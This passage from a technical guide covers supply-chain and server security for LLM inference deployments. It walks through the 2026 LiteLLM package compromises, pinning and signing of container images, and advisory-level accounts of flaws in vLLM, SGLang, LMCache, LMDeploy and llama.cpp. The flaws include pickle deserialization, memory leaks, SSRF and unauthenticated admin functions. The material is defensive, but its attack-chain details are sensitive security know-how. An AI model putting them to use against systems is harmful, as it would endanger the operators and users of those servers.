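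Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) gives 46. Neither figure fits the download at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which is consistent with the engineer's record. Download counts differ as a result, with Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) citing 46,996 over 46 minutes and PyPI counting more than 119,000 in total.

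That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of all installations were taking the newest version. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, FutureSearch found that only 283 had version limits that excluded the malicious releases.

### Which defences would have worked in March

A lockfile made before 24 March would have kept out both versions. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies.

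A waiting period, which makes an installer ignore versions younger than a chosen age, would also have worked. The installer uv already had this setting in March. Version 26.0 of pip accepts a cut-off date, and PyPI announced that 26.1 would accept an age, such as three days. The malicious versions lasted two and a half hours, so a one-day wait would have been more than enough.

However, a waiting period only helps if somebody else finds the malware before it ends. In March a programming mistake exposed the attack within minutes, but more careful malware might go undetected through a short wait. The setting also applies only to packages that installer manages. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy through the operating system's package manager, so a waiting period in pip would not have delayed the compromised scanner.

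A private mirror is a company's own package server, from which all its machines install. It helps in a case like this only if it holds back new versions, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests a delay of seven days. A mirror that fetches a package as soon as someone requests it would have passed on the malware, and might have kept serving its saved copy after PyPI removed the original. If the company's firewall blocks direct access to PyPI, a delayed mirror covers more installs than a setting in pip, including those on laptops, in build pipelines and by editor plugins of the kind that infected the FutureSearch engineer.

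Publisher attestations are signed statements about which automated workflow uploaded a file. They come with Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that replaces the long-lived token with a short-lived one, issued to a named workflow for each release. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual on the morning of 24 March. If LiteLLM had used it earlier, the environment that Trivy searched would have contained no permanent PyPI token, and that day's upload would have lacked the usual attestation. A user or an automated check would still have had to notice that the attestation was missing.

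Vulnerability scanning would not have caught the LiteLLM attack in time. A scanner compares the names and versions of installed packages with a database of known problems, and the advisory on LiteLLM appeared at 16:15 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload and about three hours after the quarantine. After that, scanning could help a company find affected machines. Trivy's role in the attack also shows that scanners themselves should be pinned and run where they cannot read credentials they do not need.

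### A malicious release with a genuine signature

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process by adding a separate release repository, Trusted Publishing and signed container images, among other changes (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, in Korean). But on 21 October an attacker published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the new process.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. LiteLLM quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to get into the tool, which contained a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. That token gave full access to every repository, and the attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

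The attacker then changed the release system to take its source code from a different repository. They started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Approval normally required a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to release bug fixes faster, but Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

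LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. An attestation from that pipeline would have named the correct workflow, because that workflow did upload the file. It could not have shown that the attacker had changed where the workflow got its code. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored image-signing key with keyless signing, but this attacker did not need to steal the key.

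The malicious package was on PyPI for about 1 hour 44 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Park cautions that this figure includes automatic downloads by mirrors and build systems, so the number of infected machines is probably lower. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models they could reach with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

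| Defence | 24 March | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile made before the attack | Stops it | Stops it |
| Lockfile refreshed during the attack | Fails | Fails |
| Three-day waiting period | Stops it | Stops it |
| Private mirror without a delay | Fails | Fails |
| Private mirror with a seven-day delay | Stops it | Stops it |
| Publisher attestation | Could have raised suspicion, but LiteLLM had none yet | Fails, because the real pipeline made the release |
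| Vulnerability scan at installation | Fails | Fails until an advisory appears |

Users can also compare the published package with the project's public source code. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) treats a mismatch as a risk. In March, neither malicious version had a GitHub release, so even a simple check for a matching version tag would have caught them. In October the tag existed, and finding the problem took more work. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the files and found one suspicious line in the build settings, which added a folder that the public source did not contain. Five files in the source package differed from the closest public commit, but four had the same harmless edits in earlier, legitimate releases. A tool that rejected every difference would therefore have rejected good versions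 of LiteLLM too, so somebody has to read the differences.

### Pinned software ages

A lockfile keeps out security fixes as reliably as it keeps out malware. The example team would have felt this with vLLM in 2026. Suppose it pinned version 0.14.0 in January to stop a model's own code from running against the team's settings:

| vLLM version | Reason to upgrade |
|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | Fixes the flaw that made the team upgrade in January |
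| 0.14.1 | Fixes another critical flaw, still present in 0.14.0 |
| 0.18.0 | Closes a remaining route to the January problem in two model families |
| 0.22.0 | Fixes a security check that Python could skip |
| 0.25.0 | Fixes further flaws discovered later |

Version 0.14.1 also contained an incomplete fix, so a team could install the recommended release and remain exposed. After January, the team needed at least four more upgrades. The loader policy's minimum of 0.22.0 was enough for the known model-loading flaws, but later fixes raise the whole server's minimum to 0.25.0.

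vLLM is only one of several hundred packages in the image, and people are finding flaws in all kinds of software faster than before. Clubic reported in November that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 out of 100,000. A team therefore cannot treat every new entry as an emergency, but it needs a way to recognise the few that are.

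A scanner can compare the lockfile with vulnerability databases every day. For each match, the team can check whether its server uses the affected code, whether a caller or a model file can reach it, and whether anyone is already exploiting it. A flaw that any chat request can trigger deserves an upgrade that day, while one in a training function that the server never calls can wait for the next routine update.

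### Waiting periods and urgent patches

A three-day waiting period also delays fixes by three days. Applying it to all four later vLLM upgrades in the table would have added 12 days of exposure over the year. That is much less than the exposure from staying on 0.14.0 for months, but those 12 days could be the most dangerous because attackers can use a published fix to locate the vulnerability.

PyPI recommends combining a waiting period with vulnerability scanning, so that security fixes can skip the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates to a project's dependencies, exempt security fixes from the wait by default. A team can also skip it manually by setting the waiting period to zero for one installation of a named version.

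The team should exempt a package from the waiting period only if the fix needs it. vLLM requires a particular version of PyTorch, so a new vLLM may bring in a new PyTorch and new GPU libraries. The team can compare the old and new lockfiles and ask for an explanation of every package that changed.

An attacker could try to exploit the exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. An advisory confirmed by outside researchers or a vulnerability database is safer to rely on than the project's release notes. The attacker in October had the GitHub owner's token and could probably have posted a false advisory in LiteLLM's own repository. Until there is outside confirmation, the team can restrict access to the vulnerable function or test the new version on a machine that holds no real credentials.

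LiteLLM's users faced the risks of both upgrading and staying on an old version in the same week. After the October attack, LiteLLM advised them to stay on version 1.106.2 or earlier. But Park reports that a vulnerability whose fix was already being distributed privately was due to become public on 27 October, six days after the malicious release. A team that froze its gateway on one of those versions would then have been running software with a publicly known flaw.

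### Software bills of materials

To respond to an advisory, a company has to know where it runs the affected package. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program or container image and the dependencies between them. Each entry usually gives the component's name, version, supplier and a unique identifier, and often its licence and digest. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX.

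A lockfile lists what an installer should install for one project, while an SBOM made from a finished image lists what a tool found in it, including the operating system's packages. After the March attack, LiteLLM distributed scripts that searched companies' build logs for the two malicious versions. A company with an SBOM for every image could have searched the SBOMs instead, though it would still have needed the logs to find temporary installations, such as those in a test run. An SBOM alone would not have shown that the package was malicious, because it would have listed the malware as an ordinary entry for LiteLLM version 1.82.8.

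Both formats can also describe AI models and datasets. A model's entry can give its architecture, the model it derives from, its training data, its licence and its known limitations. For the example team, the most useful details would be the pinned commit, the digest of the signed manifest and the origin of the chat template. If the team uses a quantised copy, that needs its own entry, with the quantisation recipe and calibration data. A tool can compute the digests from the files, but the model's developer has to describe the training data.

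Software bills of materials (SBOMs) often miss copied source code. Most SBOM tools find Python components by reading the records that installers leave. When a programmer copies a function or a whole library into another project, the copy isn't installed separately, so it has no record. For example, pip contains its own copies of more than a dozen other packages. If someone finds a flaw in one of them, searching an SBOM for that package's name may miss the copy inside pip.

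Wheels can also contain compiled libraries, such as the decoders that image-processing packages use. A Python packaging standard adopted in 2025 lets publishers include an SBOM for these libraries in the wheel but doesn't require them to. Developers of inference servers have also copied code from one another, including code with security flaws. If the team learns of a flaw in one server, it has to search the source code of any others it runs for the same function, because comparing file digests will find only exact copies of files.

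## Pinning and verifying container images

A lockfile fixes which packages go into a container image when someone builds it. The example team's two machines download a finished image, usually one that the vLLM project built, so the team also needs a way to check that it is the right one.

### What an image is made of

An image is a set of files that refer to one another by digest. Most of its size comes from layers, which are archives of file changes. The bottom layer might contain a Linux distribution, the next the GPU maker's libraries, and one near the top vLLM. The host stacks the layers into a single file system when it starts the container. A later layer can hide a file in an earlier layer but can't remove it, so if a developer copies a password into one layer and deletes it in the next, anyone who unpacks the layers can still read it.

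A configuration file holds the startup command and the environment variables. The manifest lists the digests of the configuration file and every layer. Many publishers also provide an index, which lists one manifest for each processor type, so x86 and ARM machines can use the same image name. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image Spec* defines these parts for the whole industry.

An image's digest is the SHA-256 digest of its manifest or index. Changing one byte of one library changes the digest of the layer that contains it. The manifest lists that layer's digest, so the manifest's own digest changes too, as does that of any index above it. One digest therefore identifies the exact contents of every file, even in an image of several gigabytes. An image with an index has a valid digest for the index and another for each processor's manifest, so a log and a configuration file can show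 different digests for the same image, which can look like tampering.

### Tags and digests

The team can write the line that selects its image in two ways:

```
image: vllm/vllm-openai:v0.25.0
image: vllm/vllm-openai@sha256:7c1e…94af
```

The first line uses a tag. The registry records which digest each tag currently points to, and anyone with upload permission can change that record, for "v0.25.0" as easily as for "latest". The second line uses a digest (invented and shortened here), which nobody can reassign. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, a line may contain both, and Kubernetes then uses only the digest, so the team can keep the tag for human readers.

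A moved tag reaches machines at different times. By default, Kubernetes reuses a local copy of an image with a version tag and downloads from the registry only if it has none. If the publisher moves v0.25.0 and one of the team's machines then fails, its replacement downloads the new image while the other machine keeps the old one. The two halves of the model then run on different software under the same version number.

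### Two scanners with replaced tags

On 22 April 2026, an attacker logged in to Docker Hub, a large public registry, with stolen credentials belonging to the security company Checkmarx. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that the attacker overwrote five tags of KICS, a Checkmarx tool that scans configuration files for mistakes, and created two more. The overwritten tags included "latest" and the version tag v2.1.20. The malicious KICS still scanned files properly but also sent its results, which often contain passwords and network details, to the attacker.

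Docker noticed within about half an hour. The new image had no matching release in the project's source code, and its provenance listed a different source repository, created the day before. Pinning the previous image by digest would have protected a user, but specifying the v2.1.20 tag would not have. Restoring the tags didn't help machines that had already saved the malicious copy, because Kubernetes would have kept using it by default. Docker therefore also told users to delete the image from their caches and mirrors.

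The Trivy breach in March also reached Docker Hub. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the attackers moved Trivy's "latest" tag several times over four days, once about five hours after Aqua Security deleted the first malicious image. Docker recommends pinning by digest but warns that a digest guarantees only the same bytes each time. For example, anyone who looked up and pinned the digest of KICS v2.1.21 during the half hour when that tag pointed to malware would have pinned the malware.

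### A build recipe is not a pin

Teams that store only the Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image, may be unable to recreate the same image later. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) retried 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 (72%) still built. None of the new images had the same digest as the original, partly because none of the projects had used the setting that standardises timestamps.

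The contents had changed as well. Of 1,096 image pairs whose packages the researchers could compare, only 70 had the same version of every package. In half the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages differed. The sample came from public GitHub projects. Dockerfiles from Docker's official collection built more often (88%), but *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) notes that even official base images don't match the published ones bit for bit when an outsider rebuilds them. The team should therefore keep the image itself in a registry it controls. It also can't verify somebody else's image by rebuilding it, so it has to rely on signed statements about how the builder made it.

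### From build to start

A complete path from source code to a running container has five steps:

1. The Dockerfile names its base image by digest and installs packages from a lockfile.
2. A build service creates the image and records its provenance, including the source commit and the build process.
3. The service signs the image's digest and the provenance.
4. The team copies the image, the signature and the provenance to a private registry.
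5. Before a container starts, an admission check verifies them and refuses any image that fails.

Signing doesn't protect an image that was compromised while it was being built. NVD's *CVE-2026-54232 Detail* describes a flaw in vLLM's own Dockerfile before version 0.22.1. The file installed one GPU package from its developer's website but also allowed the installer to search PyPI, where nobody had registered that package's name. An outsider could have registered the name and offered a malicious version that the installer would prefer, an attack known as dependency confusion. The image would then have received a valid signature with the malicious package inside. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54232* says the company has no evidence that this happened to any image it shipped. A lockfile containing the expected package digests would have stopped the build when the substituted package didn't match.

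How much a provenance statement is worth depends on who could have written it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, grades this in four levels, which SLSA's *Build* defines:

- **Level 0** has no requirements and rules out nothing.
- **Level 1** requires a record of how the software was built, which can catch honest mistakes such as building from the wrong commit, though anyone can forge it.
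- **Level 2** requires a hosted build service to produce and sign the record, which rules out undetected changes after the build.
- **Level 3** requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps, which rules out most tampering during the build.

Level 3 would have helped KICS users if they had also checked the provenance. The thief had Checkmarx's upload credentials, but could not have used those alone to get a provenance statement from Checkmarx's build service for Checkmarx's source code. The build levels don't protect the source code, which SLSA covers in a separate track. An attacker who can change the code or the release workflow can still get a malicious image from a sound build service. In the second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October, the attacker did this with a Python package by changing where the release workflow got its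 source code.

Copying an image to a private registry doesn't necessarily copy its signatures and provenance, which are usually separate records that identify the image by its digest. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Image and Distribution Specs v1.1 Releases* (2024) introduced a standard way to query a registry for all the records attached to a digest. If a tool copies only the image, the admission check will reject it even though the image is good. An ordinary download and upload from an x86 machine may also copy only the x86 version, so the pinned index digest won't exist in the new registry.

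If the publisher doesn't sign its images, the team can review an image and sign its digest with the team's own key. The team will probably have to do this often. In *The State of Software Supply Chain Security 2026* (2026), a survey by DigiCert, which sells signing services, no more than 17% of respondents said they always sign container images.

### What the admission check tests

Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, built such a path for GitHub and GitLab, using Sigstore's short-lived certificates and public log. On the receiving side, Kyverno, a program that enforces rules on a Kubernetes cluster, admits an image only if it passes the checks. Their design has four conditions:

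- The signature matches the image's digest.
- The certificate comes from the expected authority and names somebody on the team's list of permitted signers.
- The log's proof shows that it recorded the signing.
- The log's timestamp falls within the certificate's few minutes of validity.

An image altered on the way from the registry fails the first condition. One uploaded with a stolen registry password fails the first or second, because the thief can't sign as a permitted person. But if the attacker has stolen a permitted signer's login, the malicious image meets all four conditions, and the company has to catch it by noticing an unexpected entry in the log. If the company checks the log once an hour, the image could run for up to an hour before anyone knows.

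Fotiou and colleagues suggest admitting an image only after its log entry has reached a certain age. With hourly monitoring, a two-hour wait would leave time to spot and block a false entry. It would also delay every security fix by two hours, which is short compared with the three-day wait for packages. They analysed these attacks without staging them, and they assume that the signing service is trustworthy. The service creates the keys, so an intruder who controlled it could sign anything in any employee's name.

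If the admission check verifies the image behind the tag v0.25.0 and the machine then looks up the tag again, the tag may now point to a different image. Some admission programs avoid this by replacing the tag with the verified digest before the container starts. A team with two machines and no Kubernetes can do the same with a short script that checks the signature and then starts the image by digest.

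### What a pinned image costs

Many images receive security fixes because tags move. When the maintainers of a Linux base image publish a corrected version under the same tag, images built on it can pick up the fix at their next rebuild. *Death Is Not the End* (Tekin, Suciu and colleagues) followed 137 official Docker applications from 2018 to mid-2024, using 756,313 images. Updates through a moved base tag arrived after 3.7 days on average. When application maintainers had to edit the Dockerfile to name a newer base, updates took 242 days on average, with a median of 74.

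The comparison somewhat overstates the drawback of pinning a digest, because those manual edits switched to a different base version, which may break the application. Replacing one digest with the next under the same tag is usually safer. An update tool such as Renovate can propose the change, and the team can approve it after a test. Automatic updates also had limits. Overall, 78% of the flaws that images inherited from their bases were still open 30 days after disclosure, and fixes stopped when a base tag reached the end of its support.

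AI container images can go out of date in the same way. *chore(findings): opensource/pytorch*, a maintenance ticket in a US defence registry, lists 33 new findings in an image built on PyTorch 2.6.0, which the registry no longer supports. That version also predates the fix for the flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader.

An admission check that refuses any image with a known critical vulnerability would block nearly all widely used Docker Hub images. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 images, chosen by their own downloads and those of the images built on them. They found a known vulnerability in 96.3% and a critical one in 93.4%. The check's result would also depend on the scanner. All three vulnerability scanners agreed on only 2.7% of the distinct vulnerabilities, and only one scanner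 reported 66.8%. Trivy failed to complete on about a fifth of the images, mostly because parallel runs blocked one another, so a check that treats a failed scan as a clean one would have let all of those images through.

### Large images and GPU drivers

*ML in a Box* (2026) examined 1,993 Dockerfiles from 392 open-source machine-learning repositories. Training images had a median size of 17.25 GB, and inference images 1.7 GB. GPU images for serving large language models are often several times the inference median because they include PyTorch and the GPU maker's libraries. Machines download only the layers they don't already have, so the team should put the large, stable libraries in lower layers and its own small changes on top. An urgent fix to one Python file then takes seconds to distribute.

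The GPU libraries in the image need a recent enough driver on the host. A new vLLM image may fail to start on a machine whose driver the team hasn't updated, which could delay an emergency upgrade. NVIDIA's container software also adds some of the host's driver libraries to the container at startup. These libraries run alongside vLLM but aren't part of the image, so the image's digest doesn't cover them. The team should record the driver version next to the digest and test the image and driver together.

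An image index distinguishes processor types but not GPU brands. *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* (2025) describes a computing centre that copies vLLM's official images to its own registries but uses a separate AMD-built image on machines with AMD GPUs. A company with both kinds of machine has to pin two images and trust two publishers.

### Downloads at startup

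A pinned image can still run unpinned code. If the startup command gives vLLM only a model's Hugging Face name, vLLM downloads the newest commit whenever it finds no local copy. Some startup scripts also add missing packages by running `pip install` without a lockfile. On the morning of 24 March, a script that installed LiteLLM this way would have put the malware in a container whose image had a correct digest and a valid signature.

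The team can fix this by building the extra package into a new image from a lockfile and giving vLLM the path of a local model folder. The computing centre also sets several environment variables that stop the software from trying to use the internet. To find remaining downloads, the team can start the image on a machine with no outside connection and send it varied requests, since some programs fetch a file only when a request first needs it.

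### Where to put the weights

The team can deliver its 140 GB of weights in three ways:

| Location | What fixes the version | What a vLLM update requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the image | The image's digest | A new image, possibly with all the weights again |
| A separate artefact in the registry | The artefact's own digest | A new image only |
| A read-only volume | The signed model manifest | A new image only |

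Putting the weights in the image gives the team one digest and one signature for everything, which suits an offline site that receives its software on a disk. But if the build writes new timestamps into the weights layer, the layer's digest changes even though the weights are the same, and every machine has to download 140 GB to get a small fix to vLLM.

Version 1.1 of the Open Container Initiative's standards lets a registry store artefacts that aren't images, including models. The weights then have their own digest, and a team can use the same signing tools and access rules as for images. This works well for a company with many clusters, provided its registry accepts files as large as the weights and its servers can unpack them.

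A read-only volume is a folder that the container can read but not change. The computing centre also attaches its models as a separate folder, but its example commands don't make the folder read-only. The image's digest doesn't cover the folder's contents, so the team has to check the model manifest separately before vLLM opens the model. Using a read-only volume is the least work for two machines that already have a signed manifest, and it lets the team replace either the model or vLLM without changing the other.

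### What an image signature does not cover

An image signature doesn't rule out flaws in the software, such as the critical one in vLLM 0.14.0. It also stays valid as the software ages, so the team needs a separate way to reject old versions, such as a short list of permitted digests.

Settings outside the image determine much of a server's behaviour. The deployment file can replace the startup command, set environment variables and attach folders. An intruder who can edit that file could change one line to turn on `trust_remote_code` and point vLLM to a hostile model, without touching the image. The same file sets the container's privileges on the host. The team should therefore review changes to it like source code and have the admission check test its important settings as well as the image.

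The signature doesn't cover the host's kernel, its GPU driver or the program that starts containers either, because they aren't part of the image. An intruder who controls the host can switch off the signature check or change vLLM in memory after the check.

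## Vulnerabilities in inference servers

The example team can use digests and signatures to check that it is running the genuine vLLM, but the genuine program also has flaws. Some let anyone who can send vLLM a request or an internal message crash it or run code on its machine. In 2025 and 2026 researchers found such flaws in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and several less common inference servers, and the same few mistakes kept recurring.

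### Why there are so many ways in

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. It attributed the large number of bugs to the complicated code needed to use memory and processors very efficiently, and to the need to support many models on many kinds of hardware. More than 35% of the bugs caused something other than a crash, such as a wrong answer, a slowdown or a hang. The study concerned reliability rather than attacks, but it suggests that watching only for crashes would miss many problems.

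Data from outside enters the server at many points. vLLM's processes constantly exchange messages, in the example across two machines. Models that accept images or video need decoders, which are large libraries written mostly in C. Administrative functions, such as replacing the model, are often available alongside the public chat interface. Each model family also has its own code. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw in the code for the Nemotron-VL family that lets a caller without a login use up the server's memory. Version 0.25.0 fixed the flaw, which had been present since 0.10.2.

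The address a function listens on largely determines whether an outsider can reach it. A program listening on localhost accepts connections only from its own machine, while one listening on all interfaces accepts them from every network the machine is connected to. A model split across two machines can't use localhost for the traffic between them, so the example team has to expose at least some internal channels to a network.

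### Pickle messages from unknown senders

Many inference servers pass Python objects between their processes with pickle and ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The sender pickles an object, ZeroMQ delivers the bytes and the receiver unpickles them. ZeroMQ's Python library has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives and unpickles in one step. A pickled message, like a pickled model file, can name functions for Python to call when it unpickles the message. If the socket (the program's endpoint for network messages) accepts connections from anyone, an attacker who can reach it can run code on the receiving machine.

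In November 2025 Oligo Security reported that this mistake had spread between projects through copied code. Its researchers first found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, and then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server had borrowed from both projects. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. Other software also uses ZeroMQ, so the count doesn't show how many inference servers were vulnerable.

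Meta fixed the flaw by replacing pickle with JSON, and Modular by replacing it with MessagePack, a compact format for plain data. vLLM's developers switched the default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a shared secret. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two differ. This blocks messages from anyone who lacks the secret, but an intruder who takes over one worker machine can read the secret there and use it to attack the others. Changing the format is the stronger fix because it removes a message's ability to call functions.

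The pattern recurred in 2026. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes it in LightLLM, which forbids listening on localhost and so forces the operator to expose the channel. OSV records it twice in KTransformers, in April (*CVE-2026-26210*, 2026) and in July (*CVE-2026-63767*, 2026). The table gives the other main cases.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Server | Feature that has to be in use | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
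| March | SGLang | Multimodal generation, or serving split between machines | Version 0.5.10 |
| May | SGLang | Multimodal generation | None at disclosure |
| July | SGLang | Backup for models split by "experts" | None at disclosure |
| August | LMDeploy | Serving split between machines | Version 0.16.0 |
| October | LMCache | Cache server reachable from other machines | Version 0.5.6 |

Antiproof, a research team, explains that one of the SGLang sockets in March listened on all interfaces even if the operator had specified a single address. The repair by project contributor zwang86 (2026), *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, replaced the ordinary pickle reader with one that checks function names against lists of permitted and forbidden functions. The forbidden list was incomplete, and in July CERT/CC published CVE-2026-15969, in which an attacker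 gets past it through a function for loading LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model. Scanners for model files also have incomplete lists of forbidden functions.

VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports that LMDeploy checked whether a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it, by which time any code in the message had run. An attacker could use a request to the ordinary web interface to make LMDeploy connect to a machine of the attacker's choice as its partner, then send the malicious message from that machine. A firewall that blocks incoming connections to internal ports would therefore not have stopped the attack. LMDeploy required no API key unless the operator had set one.

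LMCache stores the intermediate results of earlier requests so that vLLM and similar servers can reuse them. It can run inside a single vLLM process or as a separate cache server that several workers share. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that on 7 October JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, a flaw in the cache server that had no fix at the time, and scored it 9.8. The flaw dates from version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, about a month before Oligo publicised the pattern.

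By default the cache server listens only on localhost, so most single-machine installations were safe. But LMCache's Kubernetes example set it to listen on all network interfaces, and in the official container images it ran as root, the account with full rights inside the container. JFrog advised operators to keep the port on the local machine or a trusted network, and warned that a firewall reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

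OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a record dated 16 October, lists version 0.5.6 as safe from the flaw. That version replaces pickle with MessagePack and a list of permitted data types, makes the examples listen on localhost and runs the containers without root privileges. It also changes the message format, so a team will probably have to upgrade all the machines that share a cache at the same time.

### Input that corrupts or leaks memory

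Python stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has reserved. The C and C++ code beneath an inference server usually has no such protection, so if it uses a wrong length or position from its input without checking it, an attacker may be able to overwrite other data and eventually run code. Operating systems make this harder by placing a program's data at random addresses, a technique called ASLR. The attacker can still overwrite memory, but does not know where particular data is stored.

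A flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, largely removed that protection. When a caller sent an invalid image, vLLM returned the image library's error message, which contained a memory address. By NVD's estimate, this reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. If each wrong guess crashed the server and a restart took a minute, the guesses would take about 8 minutes instead of more than 7,000 years. The attacker could then exploit a second flaw, in the JPEG2000 image decoder, to run code.

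The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it. It also affected several Red Hat products that include vLLM. Attackers can reach it only through the interface for images and other media. A team whose users send only text can avoid this class of flaws by serving a text-only model.

A leak of an inference server's memory can also do damage without a second flaw, because that memory contains prompts and often keys. Ollama had such a leak in 2026 (CVE-2026-7482).

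llama.cpp can split a model between machines, as vLLM does in the example. Each helper machine then runs an RPC server, which accepts tensors and instructions from the main machine and has no login. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports on CVE-2026-137567, which VulnCheck disclosed on 26 November. The RPC server normally checks that copied data fits its destination, but it skipped the check when the destination tensor had no elements. This let a caller write to other parts of memory. Build b12658 fixes the flaw, which affects only machines that run the RPC server. Nobody had reported an attack by the end of November.

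An earlier flaw in the same component, CVE-2026-34159, had a very similar cause. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE list, records that the server skipped every bounds check on a tensor when one of the tensor's fields was zero. The maintainers fixed that case in the spring. In August, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) recorded another flaw, noting that the fix had rejected the zero value but left other fields unchecked. Faisal counts three critical flaws in the component within about five weeks in the autumn, so a team that uses it should expect more.

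Requests to llama.cpp's ordinary web server can also contain hostile values. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a flaw, dated to January, in which the server accepted a negative number where only zero or more made sense, then wrote outside its memory once the conversation had filled the available space. Another flaw, fixed in November, let callers hang the server and exhaust its memory through the rules they can set for an answer's format.

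A model's output is also untrusted input to the server, because callers can influence that output and the server has to parse it. vLLM's advisory on CVE-2025-9141 describes an example.

### Requests to internal addresses

When a server downloads an image from a caller's link, it makes the request from inside the company's network. If the caller supplies an internal address, the server may contact a system that the firewall hides from the caller. This is called server-side request forgery. In a cloud, a common target is the metadata service, which gives a virtual machine its settings and, in many setups, temporary credentials.

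CVE-2026-15974, the image-link flaw in SGLang that CERT/CC published in July, is of this type and arose because the server did not check the link. LMCache's monitoring service forwards requests only to addresses on a list, but vuln.today's *Lmcache* reports that anyone who could reach the service could add an address to the list and read the replies.

The server has to check that the IP address is not internal just before it connects, and again after every redirect. Checking only the text of the link isn't enough, because an ordinary domain name can point to an internal address and a permitted website can redirect to one. Where possible, it is simpler to turn off downloads and have clients include the image in the request. The decoder still needs updates, because it has to process untrusted files either way.

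### Administrative functions without a login

Some functions are dangerous even when they work as intended. CVE-2026-15978 lets an unauthenticated attacker copy the model weights from an SGLang server that has no API keys, using only two such functions. One sets up a broadcast to other machines through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs, and the other starts the transfer.

OSV's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5, lower than the flaws that let an attacker run code, because the attacker can read data but can't change it or stop the server. The score doesn't reflect the data's value, so a company with a valuable fine-tuned model should give the flaw a higher priority than the score alone would justify.

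Wiz recommends setting API keys as an immediate workaround and limiting access to trusted networks. SGLang has one key for ordinary callers and another for administrators. A team in a hurry might set only the administrator key, but in that configuration SGLang's status function exposes the server's keys (CVE-2026-15977).

Up to version 0.5.5, LMCache's cache server left several functions open to any caller. One ran Python scripts sent by callers, and attackers could get around its restriction on imports. Another returned the program's environment variables, where many teams keep passwords and cloud keys. A caller could also delete cached results or change the storage quotas of other customers. The API that returned the environment variables listened on all network interfaces by default until the test versions of 0.5.6 restricted it to localhost.

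A record that OffSeq published on 26 November describes a flaw in LMDeploy versions 0.9.0 to 0.18.0. Callers without a login can use a function that prepares connections between machines to fill the server's memory, which can stop the service. A team that upgraded to 0.16.0 in August to remove the pickle flaw still had this one in November.

CERT/CC advises disabling unneeded functions, which also protects against undiscovered flaws in them. A team that only serves chat requests can disable most of the administrative interface.

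### Failures caused by valid requests

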